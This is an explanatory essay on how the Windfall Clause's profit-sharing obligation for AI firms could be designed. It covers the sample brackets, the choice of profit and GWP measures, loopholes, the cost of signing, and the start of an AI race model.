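# How much AI firms would owe under the Windfall Clause: designing an obligation tied to gross world product

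## The Windfall Clause and the sample rates in the 2020 report

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which a company that develops artificial intelligence promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The company signs before it has any serious prospect of earning such profits, and it owes little or nothing in ordinary years. The proposal responds to the worry that advanced AI might displace a great deal of human labour while most of its returns go to the shareholders of a few firms in a few countries.

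The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he suggested that a firm could pay out its profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above that among all of humanity. People at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, liked the idea but did little with it for some years because they were unsure whether directors could legally commit shareholders' money in this way. Cullen O'Keefe studied the question as an intern there in the summer of 2018 and concluded that directors could legally make such a commitment, as he recounted in the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020).

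*The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the proposal in detail, including the legal case and the likely objections. It also covered how much a signatory (a firm that has agreed to the Clause) would owe, which Bostrom had settled in passing.

The contract needs a rule that turns any year's profits into a payment, rather than a fixed sum, because nobody knows at signing what the firm will earn decades later or how large the world economy will be by then. A vague promise to give generously would not work, since courts generally enforce a contract only if its essential terms are reasonably definite. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) noted in *The Windfall Clause*, a short conference version of the proposal, that such a rule is a mathematical function, however simple. The 2020 report calls it the Windfall Function,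 though a plainer name is the obligation function.

Profits here are income before income taxes. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' gross domestic products in a year, about $85.8 trillion in 2018. A firm's proportional profits are its annual profits divided by GWP for the same year, so a firm that earned $858 billion in 2018 would have had proportional profits of 1%. The marginal rate is the share of its next dollar of profit that a firm owes, and the average rate is the total it owes divided by its total profit. As with income tax, the two rates can differ widely.

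### Six criteria, and where they conflict

O'Keefe and colleagues set out six criteria for the function. *Transparency* means that outsiders can easily work out what a signatory owes and check whether it has paid. *Scale-sensitivity* (called "elasticity" in the conference version) means that the payment depends on the size of the world economy in the year it falls due, because a profit that would look like a windfall today might look modest in a much larger economy. *Adequacy* means that payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the Clause, even if other measures are also needed.

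Under *pre-windfall commitment*, the least obvious of the six, signatories pay small amounts well before their profits become extraordinary. This lets firms and recipients set up their procedures while little is at stake. A firm with a record of paying would also find it harder to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

*Incentive alignment* requires that a signatory always keep more money when it earns more. Bostrom's original version fails this test because its 100% marginal rate above the ceiling gives shareholders no reason to want further profit. A sudden jump in the total owed would also fail. Suppose a firm owed nothing while its profits were below 1% of GWP, but 20% of *all* its profits once they reached that threshold. On reaching it, the firm would keep only 0.8% of GWP, and its profits would have to grow to 1.25% of GWP before it again kept 1%. Firms near the threshold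 could sensibly waste money on unneeded equipment to stay below it.

Finally, *competitiveness* requires that signatories be able to compete with non-signatories and still have enough left to reinvest. A firm earning several percent of world output would make a noticeable share of the world's investment, so a heavy charge on it could slow growth for everyone.

Adequacy conflicts most with the others. A larger payment leaves less for the firm's investors, and a rival outside the Clause can offer them the same success without the deduction. In a comment on O'Keefe's forum announcement of the proposal, *FHI Report* (2020), a user writing as Larks calculated that an investment returning 20% before tax would return only 5% after a corporate tax of about 25% and a Clause payment of 50%, probably too little to be worth making. The 50% rate is the highest of the sample rates and would apply only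 to a firm earning more than a tenth of world output. At the 20% rate, the same investment would return 11%. O'Keefe agreed that the Clause would discourage innovation to some extent, but thought its benefits probably outweighed this harm.

Other conflicts are milder. Early payments build a record of compliance, but O'Keefe and colleagues accept that they may make firms harder to recruit. Scale-sensitivity slightly reduces transparency because GWP is an estimate that someone could dispute, so they suggest naming a body such as the World Bank in the contract and using its figure. Transparency also limits how finely anyone can tune the rates. A marginal rate that rose smoothly would avoid abrupt steps, but fewer people would understand it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe said that the team had considered several designs before choosing one that resembles an income tax, so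 that people other than the signatories could understand what the firms had agreed to.

### The sample brackets

The sample function divides proportional profits into four brackets, each with its own marginal rate. The last two columns of this table can be calculated from the first two.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Total owed at the top of the bracket | Average rate at the top of the bracket |
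|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | nothing | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% of GWP | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.809% of GWP | 46.8% |

The same schedule can be written as a formula. Let x be proportional profits as a fraction, so that 2% of GWP is 0.02. The sum owed for the year is GWP × f(x), where:

- f(x) = 0, for x up to 0.001
- f(x) = 0.01 × (x − 0.001), for x between 0.001 and 0.01
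- f(x) = 0.00009 + 0.20 × (x − 0.01), for x between 0.01 and 0.1
- f(x) = 0.01809 + 0.50 × (x − 0.1), for x above 0.1

The constants 0.00009 and 0.01809 are what the firm already owes on the lower brackets. Including them keeps the total obligation from jumping at the thresholds, although the marginal rate does jump. Because the marginal rate never exceeds 50%, a signatory always keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax. In that sense the schedule meets the incentive criterion everywhere, including at the 1% threshold, where the marginal rate rises from 1% to 20%.

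O'Keefe and colleagues chose the rates by comparison with what firms already pay. A typical Fortune 500 company gives away about 1% of its pre-tax earnings, which matches the rate in the second bracket. The 20% rate is just below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, so a very successful signatory would in effect pay a second corporate tax. They had no precedent for the 50% rate in the top bracket. They found it hard to imagine any firm reaching that bracket, and reasoned that a firm that did would face so little competition that the rate would not unduly hold it back.

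The report's first example is a firm with profits of 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 2%. The last two bands contribute 0.009% and 0.2% of GWP, for a total of 0.209%, or about 10.5% of the firm's profits. At 2018's GWP, the firm would have earned roughly $1.7 trillion and donated about $179 billion.

The second example uses dollar amounts and a date. A signatory earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The year comes from a survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast for machines outperforming people at all economically relevant tasks was 2061, and the GWP figure from a long-term OECD forecast. The $5 trillion is there only for ease of illustration. Proportional profits are then just under 1.9%, and the payment builds up as follows:

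- 0% of the first $268 billion, which is nothing
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion
- 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, more than all American charitable giving in 2018. It is also only 9.8% of the firm's profits. In both examples the firm faces a marginal rate of 20% and pays about half that on average, because its first 1% of GWP in profits goes almost free. (The OECD figure contains no AI boom. If AI made the world economy much larger by 2060, the same $5 trillion would be a smaller share of it and the firm would owe less.)

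### When payments start, and when profits count as a windfall

Payments start when a firm's annual profit passes 0.1% of GWP, but O'Keefe and colleagues speak of "windfall profits" only from about 1% of GWP. In 2018 terms, these thresholds were about $86 billion and $858 billion. A signatory exactly at the higher threshold would have owed about $7.7 billion, less than a penny per dollar of profit. Crossing that threshold causes no sudden jump in what the firm owes, but it then owes 20 cents of each additional dollar of profit.

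The 1% line is a proxy for an idea that is harder to measure. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe described a windfall as more than an AI developer could expect to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI, and put it at trillions of dollars a year or above 1% of world GDP. The sample function takes the firm's consolidated profits, including those of its subsidiaries, from its financial statements and divides them by GWP, regardless of whether there was a breakthrough.

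Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the most profitable firm of 2018, with about $111 billion in profits, or 0.129% of GWP. If it had signed the clause, it would have owed 1% of its profits above 0.1% of GWP, or roughly $250 million. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, about 0.07% of GWP, and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues write at one point that no existing firm earned enough to owe anything. That was true of technology companies at the time, but their own figure for Aramco contradicts the broader claim. They found no firm in history whose profits would have reached the 20% bracket.

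Descriptions of the Clause often mention only the higher threshold. The Future of Life Institute, for example, describes a commitment that takes effect when profits exceed a level such as 1% of world GDP, and says the most profitable company in the world is several hundred billion dollars short of that. Under the sample brackets, a signatory would start paying long before its profits reached that level.

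### An illustration, and six ways to change it

O'Keefe and colleagues offered these numbers as a proof of concept and a baseline for others to improve on. In the interview O'Keefe went further, saying he would be very surprised if this turned out to be the right function, because the team had explored so few of the possibilities. Under the heading "Directions for Further Investigation", the 2020 report describes six kinds of variation:

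- The thresholds, the rates and the number of brackets could all change, or a smoothly rising rate could replace the brackets.
- The function could use a measure other than proportional profits, such as absolute profits or, more promisingly in the authors' view, market capitalization, the total value of the firm's shares.
- The terms could depend on the firm's position when it signs, with smaller payments for a firm that is likelier to reach windfall profits, since the same promise costs that firm more in expectation.
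- The firm could owe shares instead of dollars, for example through bonds that a nonprofit could convert into stock only if windfall profits arrived.
- A cap could limit the dividends that any one share pays out, with the excess going to the Clause, much as OpenAI at the time limited its first investors to one hundred times what they had put in.
- The function could take account of the taxes a signatory pays, which the authors left out because of the legal and economic complexity.

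OpenAI has since dropped its profit cap, in its October 2025 recapitalization, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. OpenAI's nonprofit now holds ordinary equity in the business, then worth about $130 billion, and will receive more if the company reaches a valuation milestone, as board chair Taylor (2025) explained in *Built to benefit everyone*. This arrangement is closer to an obligation in shares, triggered by market value, than to a cap on returns.

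## Choosing the measure, the thresholds and the rates

### Which profits count

Nvidia, the American designer of AI chips, shows how much depends on the choice of profit figure. For the financial year that ended in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported operating income of $130.4 billion and net income of $120.1 billion. Income before tax was $141.45 billion, according to the extract from Nvidia's annual filing in edgar.tools' *Income Taxes*. That figure includes about $11 billion of interest and other income from outside its ordinary operations. World output in 2025 was about $118.2 trillion, so all three figures put Nvidia above 0.1% of GWP, where the sample brackets begin to charge 1%, but the amount owed would differ greatly depending on which figure was used.

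| Nvidia's profit figure | Amount | Share of 2025 GWP | Owed under the sample brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before tax | $141.5 billion | 0.120% | $233 million |
| Operating income | $130.4 billion | 0.110% | $122 million |
| Net income | $120.1 billion | 0.102% | $19 million |

The 2020 definition, income before income taxes, corresponds to the top row. O'Keefe and colleagues do not seem to have followed it, since the 2018 figures they quote for Apple and Saudi Aramco appear to be profits after tax. If so, Aramco would have owed more than the roughly $250 million those figures imply.

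The contract should also measure profit before deducting the Clause payment. Otherwise a firm could book the payment as an expense, which would lower the profit used to calculate it. The 20% marginal rate would then effectively be 16.7%, and the 50% rate 33.3%.

Reinvestment is harder to handle. In a note to their definition, O'Keefe and colleagues leave accounting methods for later discussion, in particular how firms could reinvest prudently without being penalised under the Clause. Ordinary accounting treats different investments differently. Research salaries reduce profit in the year the firm pays them, while a data centre reduces it gradually, as the building and its chips lose value. Suppose two firms each take in 2% of GWP more than their running costs and reinvest all of it. The firm that spends the money on research reports no profit and owes nothing. The firm that builds data centres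 reports most of the 2% as profit and owes up to 0.209% of GWP, though it has already spent the cash. A deduction for all reinvestment would treat the two firms alike, but a firm that kept growing could then put off paying indefinitely.

Measuring profit one year at a time also makes the amount a firm owes depend on how its profit is spread across years. A firm that earns 1% of GWP in each of two years owes 0.018% of GWP in total. If it earned 2% in one year and nothing in the next, it would owe 0.209%, nearly twelve times as much on the same profit. Averaging profits over several years would remove most of this difference but would delay the first payment.

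### Market value or return on capital

O'Keefe and colleagues favour market capitalization among the alternatives to profits because it is harder to manipulate. Managers can lower reported profit by shifting costs and revenues, but they cannot easily lower the share price without angering shareholders. The drawback, they say, is that a firm might have to pay in a year when it makes no profit.

That drawback is serious for AI companies, whose share prices may rest on profits that investors expect many years later. Such a firm would have to borrow or sell shares to pay. An annual charge on market value would also fall on the same expected profits each year, including profits that never arrive. And a private company has no daily share price, so the parties would have to agree on a valuation. Market value works better as a one-off trigger for handing over shares, which requires no cash from the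 firm.

The clause could instead charge only profit above a normal return on the capital invested. Economists call this excess an economic rent, meaning the return above the minimum needed to persuade someone to invest. *Taxing Windfall Profits in the Energy Sector* (Baunsgaard and Vernon, 2022), a note for the International Monetary Fund, recommends taxing only the rents from oil, gas and coal extraction. A tax on rents alone should not deter investment, because any project worth undertaking before the tax remains so after it. An ordinary profit tax also falls on the normal return, so it can make a marginal project not worth undertaking.

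The sample brackets contain no such test. They measure how large a firm's profit is, and a large profit may be an unexceptional return on an enormous investment. Take a world economy of $100 trillion and two firms:

- One earns $2 trillion on capital of $25 trillion, a return of 8%. Its profits are 2% of GWP and it owes $209 billion.
- The other earns $500 billion on capital of $1 trillion, a return of 50%. Its profits are 0.5% of GWP and it owes $4 billion.

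If the normal return were 10%, the first firm would have no excess profit and the second would have $400 billion.

The instrument that Baunsgaard and Vernon rank best at targeting rents taxes cash flow. A project's early losses go into a running balance, which grows each year at the threshold rate of return. The tax applies only after later earnings have paid off the balance. With a 10% threshold, an investment of $100 billion becomes a balance of $110 billion after a year. Earnings of $60 billion then reduce it to $50 billion, which grows to $55 billion over the next year. A second $60 billion clears the balance and leaves $5 billion to tax. This method would solve the reinvestment problem, since the full cost of a data centre would enter the balance on the day the firm paid for it. It would also give a firm credit for its years of losses, which the sample function leaves out.

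The drawback is complexity. Baunsgaard and Vernon note that the threshold rate is contentious and that the authorities have to audit revenues and costs project by project. This would be harder for an AI firm than for an oil field, which has boundaries, because one AI model may serve dozens of products and much of the firm's capital is research and know-how that its accounts record poorly. A simpler option they list is an extra tax on company profits once profitability passes a threshold, with rates that can rise with the return on assets. They rate it low to medium at targeting rents but easy to administer. The sample function resembles this tax but uses size in place of profitability.

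Size is still a defensible test for the Windfall Clause, since a firm that earned 2% of GWP would concentrate income among its shareholders however much capital it had used. The argument from rents matters more for setting the rates, because the less a measure distinguishes exceptional returns from normal ones, the more a high rate will discourage ordinary investment.

### Which measure of world output

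GWP can be measured in at least two ways. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates and at $210.3 trillion at purchasing power parity, which allows for the lower price of many goods and services in poorer countries. The 0.1% threshold is therefore $118 billion on the first measure and $210 billion on the second. Nvidia would owe $233 million on the first and nothing on the second. The difference is much larger for a firm with profits of $2 trillion, which would owe about $174 billion at market rates but only $18 billion at purchasing power parity, because its profits would then fall just short of 1% of GWP.

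O'Keefe and colleagues used market rates without discussing the alternative. Market rates are the more natural choice, since a firm converts its foreign earnings into dollars at those rates, but they expose the obligation to currency movements. When the dollar rises, the dollar value of other countries' output falls, so a firm that earns mostly in dollars has a larger share of GWP without earning more.

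The figures also change after publication. In October 2025 the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) projected that year's output at $117.2 trillion, about $1 trillion below the April 2026 figure. This upward revision would reduce Nvidia's payment by only $10 million. A firm in the 20% bracket, however, would owe 20% of its profits minus 0.191% of GWP, so the same revision would save it $1.9 billion. Besides naming the World Bank or the IMF as the source, the contract must therefore say which edition counts, whether later revisions change the amount owed, and which year's GWP applies to a firm whose financial year ends in January.

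GWP counts only the value each firm adds to the goods and services it buys from others, while revenue counts the full price at every stage. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2 and the baker sells the bread for $5, total revenue is $8 but only $5 counts toward GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues overlook this difference when they explain why the 50% bracket is hard to imagine. They say that a firm with profits of 10% of GWP and an unusually high profit margin of 20% would receive at least half of the world's revenue. But its revenue would equal half of GWP, which is less than half of the world's revenue. If total revenue were twice GWP, for example, the firm would receive a quarter of it.

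The 20% margin also looks low now. NVIDIA (2026) reported annual pre-tax profit of $141.45 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion, a margin of about 65%. At that margin, a firm would still have to be extraordinarily large to reach the 50% bracket, but it would need revenue of about 15% of GWP, rather than the 50% of GWP required at a 20% margin.

### Where to put the thresholds

At least one firm in the AI business, Nvidia, could now reach the first paying bracket, but it would owe only about 0.16% of its pre-tax profit. A typical Fortune 500 company gives away about 1%. A signatory's average rate does not reach 1% until its profits pass 1% of GWP. Unless the contract requires Clause payments to be in addition to existing donations, a signatory in the second bracket could meet its obligation by redirecting gifts it would have made anyway.

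The width of the second bracket determines how much practice firms and recipients get before large sums are due. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unlikely that profits would ever jump quickly from the free bracket to the 20% one. Nvidia's pre-tax profit was $33.8 billion in the year to January 2024, $84.0 billion the year after and $141.5 billion the year after that. As a share of GWP, it rose from about 0.03% to 0.12% in two years. That share would have to grow more than eightfold to reach 1%, and few companies of that size could keep up such a pace. One that did would cross the whole second bracket in about four years.

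The 1% threshold has a much larger effect on the amounts. At 2025's GWP it is $1.18 trillion, and a firm at that level would owe $10.6 billion. If the 20% rate began at 0.5% of GWP instead, the same firm would owe $123 billion. Doubling the 1% rate in the second bracket would add only $10.6 billion. For any firm that earns between 0.5% and 2% of GWP, where the 20% rate starts affects the amount owed more than anything else in the schedule.

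There is no obvious figure to put in its place. Later descriptions of the Clause have mostly repeated the original one: Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, which deals with a fund to receive the money, proposes no other threshold and no rates. A lower threshold would make it likelier that the Clause pays out something substantial, and for the same reason it would raise the expected present cost of signing. (That cost is the sum of future payments, discounted to today and multiplied by the probability that they fall due.)

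### The jump from 1% to 20%

A signatory that hides one more dollar of profit saves the marginal rate on that dollar, and this saving jumps from 1 cent to 20 cents at the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that, because the total owed rises steadily, no signatory should ever face a sudden increase in its incentive to keep profits artificially low.

Tax economists use the word "bunching" for the clustering of taxpayers just below a point where the rate rises. A signatory could bunch most easily by moving profits between years. Suppose a firm expects to earn 0.9% of GWP this year and 1.1% next year. If it can bring forward 0.1% of GWP in profits, or about $118 billion, by recording revenue sooner or costs later, it saves 19 cents on each dollar, or $22 billion in total. A firm well inside the 20% bracket in both years would change only the date of payment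 by doing this, but it would still save 20 cents on every dollar it could permanently remove from its reported profits.

Researchers can detect bunching among thousands of taxpayers by counting how many fall just below a threshold. The Clause might have one or two signatories near a threshold, so the only evidence of bunching would be in their accounts. That makes it more important to remove the incentive to stay below the threshold.

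Extra brackets with rates of 5% and 10% would break the jump into smaller steps, and a smooth rate would remove it. The marginal rate could, for example, rise in a straight line from zero at 0.1% of GWP to 20% at 1.9%, then stay at 20% until the top bracket. If u is the amount by which a firm's proportional profits exceed 0.001, the firm owes about 5.56 × u² × GWP along the rising part. At 1.9% of GWP it owes 0.180% of GWP, close to the 0.189% it would owe under the sample brackets. At 1% of GWP it owes 0.045%, five times the sample figure. A smooth schedule that raises as much from very large firms has to charge more just below the old threshold or more somewhere above it. The schedule would be slightly less transparent, because a squared term is harder to explain to the public, but a company's accountants could easily calculate it.

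### Corporate tax on top

Taxes affect how much the sample rates would cost a firm. Under US law as O'Keefe and colleagues described it in 2020, a company could deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. The sample function's average rate reaches 10% when profits reach 1.91% of GWP, so beyond that point the firm would pay tax on part of what it gave away. The next table shows what happens to one extra dollar of profit, assuming that all of the firm's profit is subject to the 21% US federal rate and that the firm cannot carry unused deductions into other years.

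| Position of the firm | Owed under the Clause | Corporate tax | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a signatory | nothing | 21.0 cents | 79.0 cents |
| Profits of 1% to 1.91% of GWP | 20 cents | 16.8 cents | 63.2 cents |
| Profits of 1.91% to 10% of GWP | 20 cents | 18.9 cents | 61.1 cents |
| Profits above 10% of GWP | 50 cents | 18.9 cents | 31.1 cents |

The 20% rate costs shareholders about 16 to 18 cents on the dollar after tax, which a dominant firm could probably bear. In the top bracket, the firm keeps less than a third of each dollar of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the Clause to affect investment much as a rise in corporate tax would. They cite several studies in which higher corporate taxes reduced investment, though economists disagree about how much. They also accept that workers appear to bear part of the existing corporate tax, and ask for economic analysis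 of whether the Clause would burden workers unfairly.

A government might tax windfall profits itself, and a private contract could not prevent that. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend that an appropriate tax should replace the Clause obligation, so that owing both does not overburden the firm. They would accept a well-designed and widely accepted global tax as a replacement, but not a badly designed national one. Since no one could write that distinction into the contract in advance, they suggest that a signatory could petition an independent international body, which would then be deciding who receives enormous sums. A fixed formula, such as a credit for any corporate tax above a stated rate, would be more predictable, but it would let the government of the firm's home country take money meant for the whole world by raising its tax rate.

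### One large firm or several smaller ones

Because the rates rise with each firm's profits, the total owed depends heavily on how many firms share the market. If one firm earns 4.5% of GWP, it owes 0.709% of GWP, or $838 billion at 2025 values. If five firms earn 0.9% each, they owe a combined 0.04%, or $47 billion, even though total profits are the same and AI has presumably replaced just as many workers.

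O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI might become a natural oligopoly, with one or a few dominant firms, but the sample function would raise adequate sums only if the number were very small. One could defend collecting less when profits are split among several firms, because five competing firms pose less of a threat than one very large one. The function would also discourage mergers, since two firms that earned 0.9% of GWP each would together owe ten times as much after combining.

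By the same arithmetic, a firm could owe less by splitting up. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the simplest version, in which a signatory moves profits to a subsidiary, parent or sister company that never signed. They propose binding the parent company and adding together its profits and those of all its subsidiaries. Accounting rules make this easier, since a parent's income statement should already include the earnings of any majority-owned subsidiary. A court might also treat the transfer as fraudulent, or as a breach of the duty to perform a contract in good faith.

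These replies work less well against a spin-off, in which a company turns a division into a separate firm and gives the shares to its own shareholders. The new firm has no parent, although at first the same people own both companies. If the firm with 4.5% of GWP divided itself into five equal companies through spin-offs, its shareholders would save $791 billion a year. The contract could require successor companies to keep calculating the obligation on their combined profits and to share the bill. That seems fair after a voluntary split, but less so years later, when the companies have different owners and compete with one another, or after a court has ordered the break-up to restore competition.

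A more thorough remedy would apply the brackets to the combined profits of all signatories and divide the amount owed in proportion to each firm's profits. Five firms that each earned 0.9% of GWP would then owe a total of 0.709% of GWP, or 15.8% of their profits, and a firm could not reduce its obligation by splitting up. But each firm's bill would rise with the profits of other signatories, and a firm that stayed outside the Clause would have a larger advantage than before.

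The remaining way for a signatory to avoid the obligation is to sell its windfall-generating AI to a firm that has not signed the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sale price would count towards the seller's profit, so the seller would owe a share of it under the Clause, and its shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI is worth to the seller.

Under the sample brackets, the deterrent to selling the AI is even stronger than they suggest. Suppose the AI earns 2% of GWP every year, which makes it worth 20% of one year's GWP at a 10% discount rate. If the firm keeps it, the Clause payments have a present value of 2.09% of GWP. If the firm sells it for 20% of GWP and records the whole price as profit in one year, half of the price falls in the top bracket and the firm owes 6.809% of GWP. The buyer would have to offer more than 29% of GWP to leave the seller's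 shareholders better off than if the firm had kept the AI.

A signatory could avoid most of its expected obligation by selling early. Suppose the same AI is still an unproven project with a 1% chance of success, and is therefore worth 0.2% of GWP, or about $236 billion. A signatory that sold it at that price would owe $1.2 billion. If it kept the project, the expected present cost of the Clause would be about $25 billion. Directors with a duty to their shareholders would have a reason to sell, and if the project later succeeded under a buyer that had never signed, none of the windfall would fall under the Clause. To close this gap, the contract would have to require any buyer of a signatory's important AI assets to take on the obligation, well before anyone knows which assets will prove important.

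## Setting terms that AI firms would sign

Signing the Windfall Clause is voluntary, so a company's directors must be able to defend the terms to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they can, because the payments are distant and unlikely when the company signs.

Their legal argument also depends on this. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, lets directors give away company money if the gift is reasonable, and its courts use the tax deduction limit for corporate gifts as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, as it would judge stock options, even though an eventual payment of several hundred billion dollars might look unreasonable. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the whole company at $100 million. The more than $5.3 billion he later made from them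 before tax does not mean the grant was excessive when it was made.

### What signing costs

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected present cost of signing using the earlier example of a signatory that owes $488.12 billion in 2060. They assume that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching that position and then owing the same sum every year forever, and that otherwise it would owe nothing. They discount at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms. The payments would have a present value of $64.934 billion if the windfall were certain, so a 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649.34 million.

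They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method is to divide by 1.1, which is the same as multiplying by about 0.909. The difference is small in any one year but compounds over 41 years, and the usual method gives about $1.08 billion. In general, if a yearly payment A starts in T years with probability p, and the discount rate is r:

expected present cost = p × A ÷ (r × (1 + r)^(T − 1))

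The discount rate may also be too high. The payment is in 2010 dollars, so inflation is already removed, but quoted costs of capital usually include it. At a discount rate of 8%, the cost would be $2.8 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare their $649 million with the cash donations of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave about $414 million in 2010 dollars. But Gilead gave that sum in a single year, while the cost of the Clause covers all future payments. At a 10% discount rate, $1.08 billion today is equivalent to about $108 million a year forever, roughly a quarter of Gilead's donations, so signing would cost a firm with such remote prospects even less than their comparison suggests.

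The result depends mainly on the 1% chance and the 41-year wait. Suppose instead that a firm in 2026 has a 10% chance of owing the same $488.12 billion a year from 2035. The following figures are recalculations and are not in the 2020 report.

| Chance of the windfall | Payments start in 41 years | Payments start in 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.08 billion | $22.8 billion |
| 10% | $10.8 billion | $228 billion |

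The 10% is an assumption, not an estimate for any actual firm. Still, signing early is cheap only if the windfall is unlikely and far away. The date matters more than the odds here, because making the payments 32 years earlier multiplies the cost by 21. A board could treat $1.08 billion as a large charitable programme, but it would need a much better reason to accept an expected cost of $228 billion.

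However, the Clause costs the firm 9.8% of its expected pre-tax earnings in all four cases. A 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2035 is worth about $2.3 trillion before tax, while the prospects of the firm in the top left corner are worth much less.

### Lower rates for likelier winners

Charging firms less if they are more likely to win, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, would defeat the purpose of the Clause if the aim were to equalize expected cost across firms. To bring the expected cost in the bottom right corner down to $1.08 billion, the yearly payment would have to fall from $488 billion to $2.3 billion, about 0.05% of the firm's profits. Halving the payment would keep it substantial, but the expected cost would still be $114 billion.

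Such a rule would also reward delay, because a firm that expected to do well could get easier terms by waiting until its prospects improved. Yet O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive because firms will become less willing to sign as their prospects improve. Someone would also have to estimate each firm's prospects. The firm knows the most about them and would have a reason to exaggerate, as it may already do when it raises money.

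A discount for signing early would avoid these problems. The contract could offer lower rates to any firm that joined before its market value or revenue passed a stated level, and outsiders could check whether a firm qualified. But firms already past that level, which are the most likely to earn a windfall, would face both the highest expected cost and the highest rates.

The firms that sign most readily may be the ones least likely to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues accept a version of this point when they answer the worry that signing would look like a boast about future profits. If managers serve their shareholders, they say, a firm's willingness to sign is evidence that it doesn't have a good chance of a windfall soon. A long list of signatories could still leave out the firm that eventually earns one.

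### What a firm gets in return

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill among customers, an advantage in recruitment and some protection from hostile governments. These benefits could start on the day of signing, long before any large payment, though a firm would gain less from that delay if it lasted nine years rather than 41.

On recruitment, *The Windfall Clause* cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. One pledge would probably not move a firm from the second group to the first, but a smaller wage reduction might be enough. A firm with a $2 billion wage bill could cover a cost of $108 million a year by paying 5.4% less. The $228 billion case is equivalent to $22.8 billion a year, more than ten times that wage bill.

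Lower political risk is a more promising incentive for a likely winner because its value grows with the windfall. Suppose a firm would otherwise face a 20% chance of losing all its windfall profits to expropriation. If the Clause takes 9.8% of profits, signing pays for itself if it reduces that chance to about 11%, however likely the windfall is.

Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government the equivalent of $22 million to $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

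It is very uncertain how much the Clause would protect a firm that signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that nationalising a firm that had promised to share its profits globally would anger other countries. But a government could still tax the firm on top of its payments under the Clause, and signing might even make the firm a target.

### Raising money under the Clause

Investors might prefer a rival that has not signed. If a start-up's whole value came from its chance of earning the $5 trillion windfall, its investors could expect only 90.2% of what they would get from the same success at a firm that had not signed. The start-up would have to sell about 11% more shares to raise the same money. The effect is negligible for a firm that gets little of its value from a possible windfall, which is how O'Keefe and colleagues see most signatories. It is larger for an AI developer whose investors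 are paying mainly for that chance.

Their best answer is to let the firm pay in shares, for instance through bonds that a nonprofit could convert after a windfall. Suppose the firm has 900 million shares and the bonds convert into another 100 million. After conversion, the nonprofit owns 10% of the company and the existing shareholders own 90%. If the firm needs new capital before then, it can sell preferred shares, whose holders have a claim on the windfall ahead of the nonprofit and so have little reason to care about the Clause.

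Issuing preferred shares moves the cost onto the ordinary shareholders and the nonprofit. Buyers of ordinary shares would account for the likely dilution, so the method helps a firm mainly in later funding rounds. A firm could also avoid the obligation by selling so many preferred shares that little was left for the nonprofit, so the contract would have to limit how much of the windfall those shares could claim. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the firm might have to amend its charter to create the preferred shares, and that the nonprofit's shares should carry no votes.

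### A race in which signing pays

A firm might also sign because the Clause makes its rivals less reckless. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the Clause to an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Firms in the model compete to build a transformative AI system, and precautions slow them down. If the winner's system causes a disaster, every firm gets zero. The model has five main quantities:

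- *Safety* is the chance, from 0 to 1, that the winner avoids disaster. Each unit of safety costs a firm one unit of its capability in the race.
- The *lead* is the difference in capability between the best firm and the second best.
- *Enmity* measures how much a firm dislikes losing. At 0 a rival's safe win is as good as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as disaster.
- The *pledge* is the share of the prize that the winner donates.
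- *Donation enmity* measures how much a firm dislikes giving money away, on the same scale. At 0.4, a donated dollar is worth 60 cents of a dollar kept.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading firm has a lead of 0.25 and enmity is 0.8, so each firm values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 0.2. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful, the second firm can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. If the leader's safety is s, the second firm can win by choosing safety just below s − 0.25, for an expected payoff of about s − 0.25. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.2 × s. The two payoffs are equal when s is 0.3125, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level without losing the race. At that level, the chance of disaster is nearly 69%.

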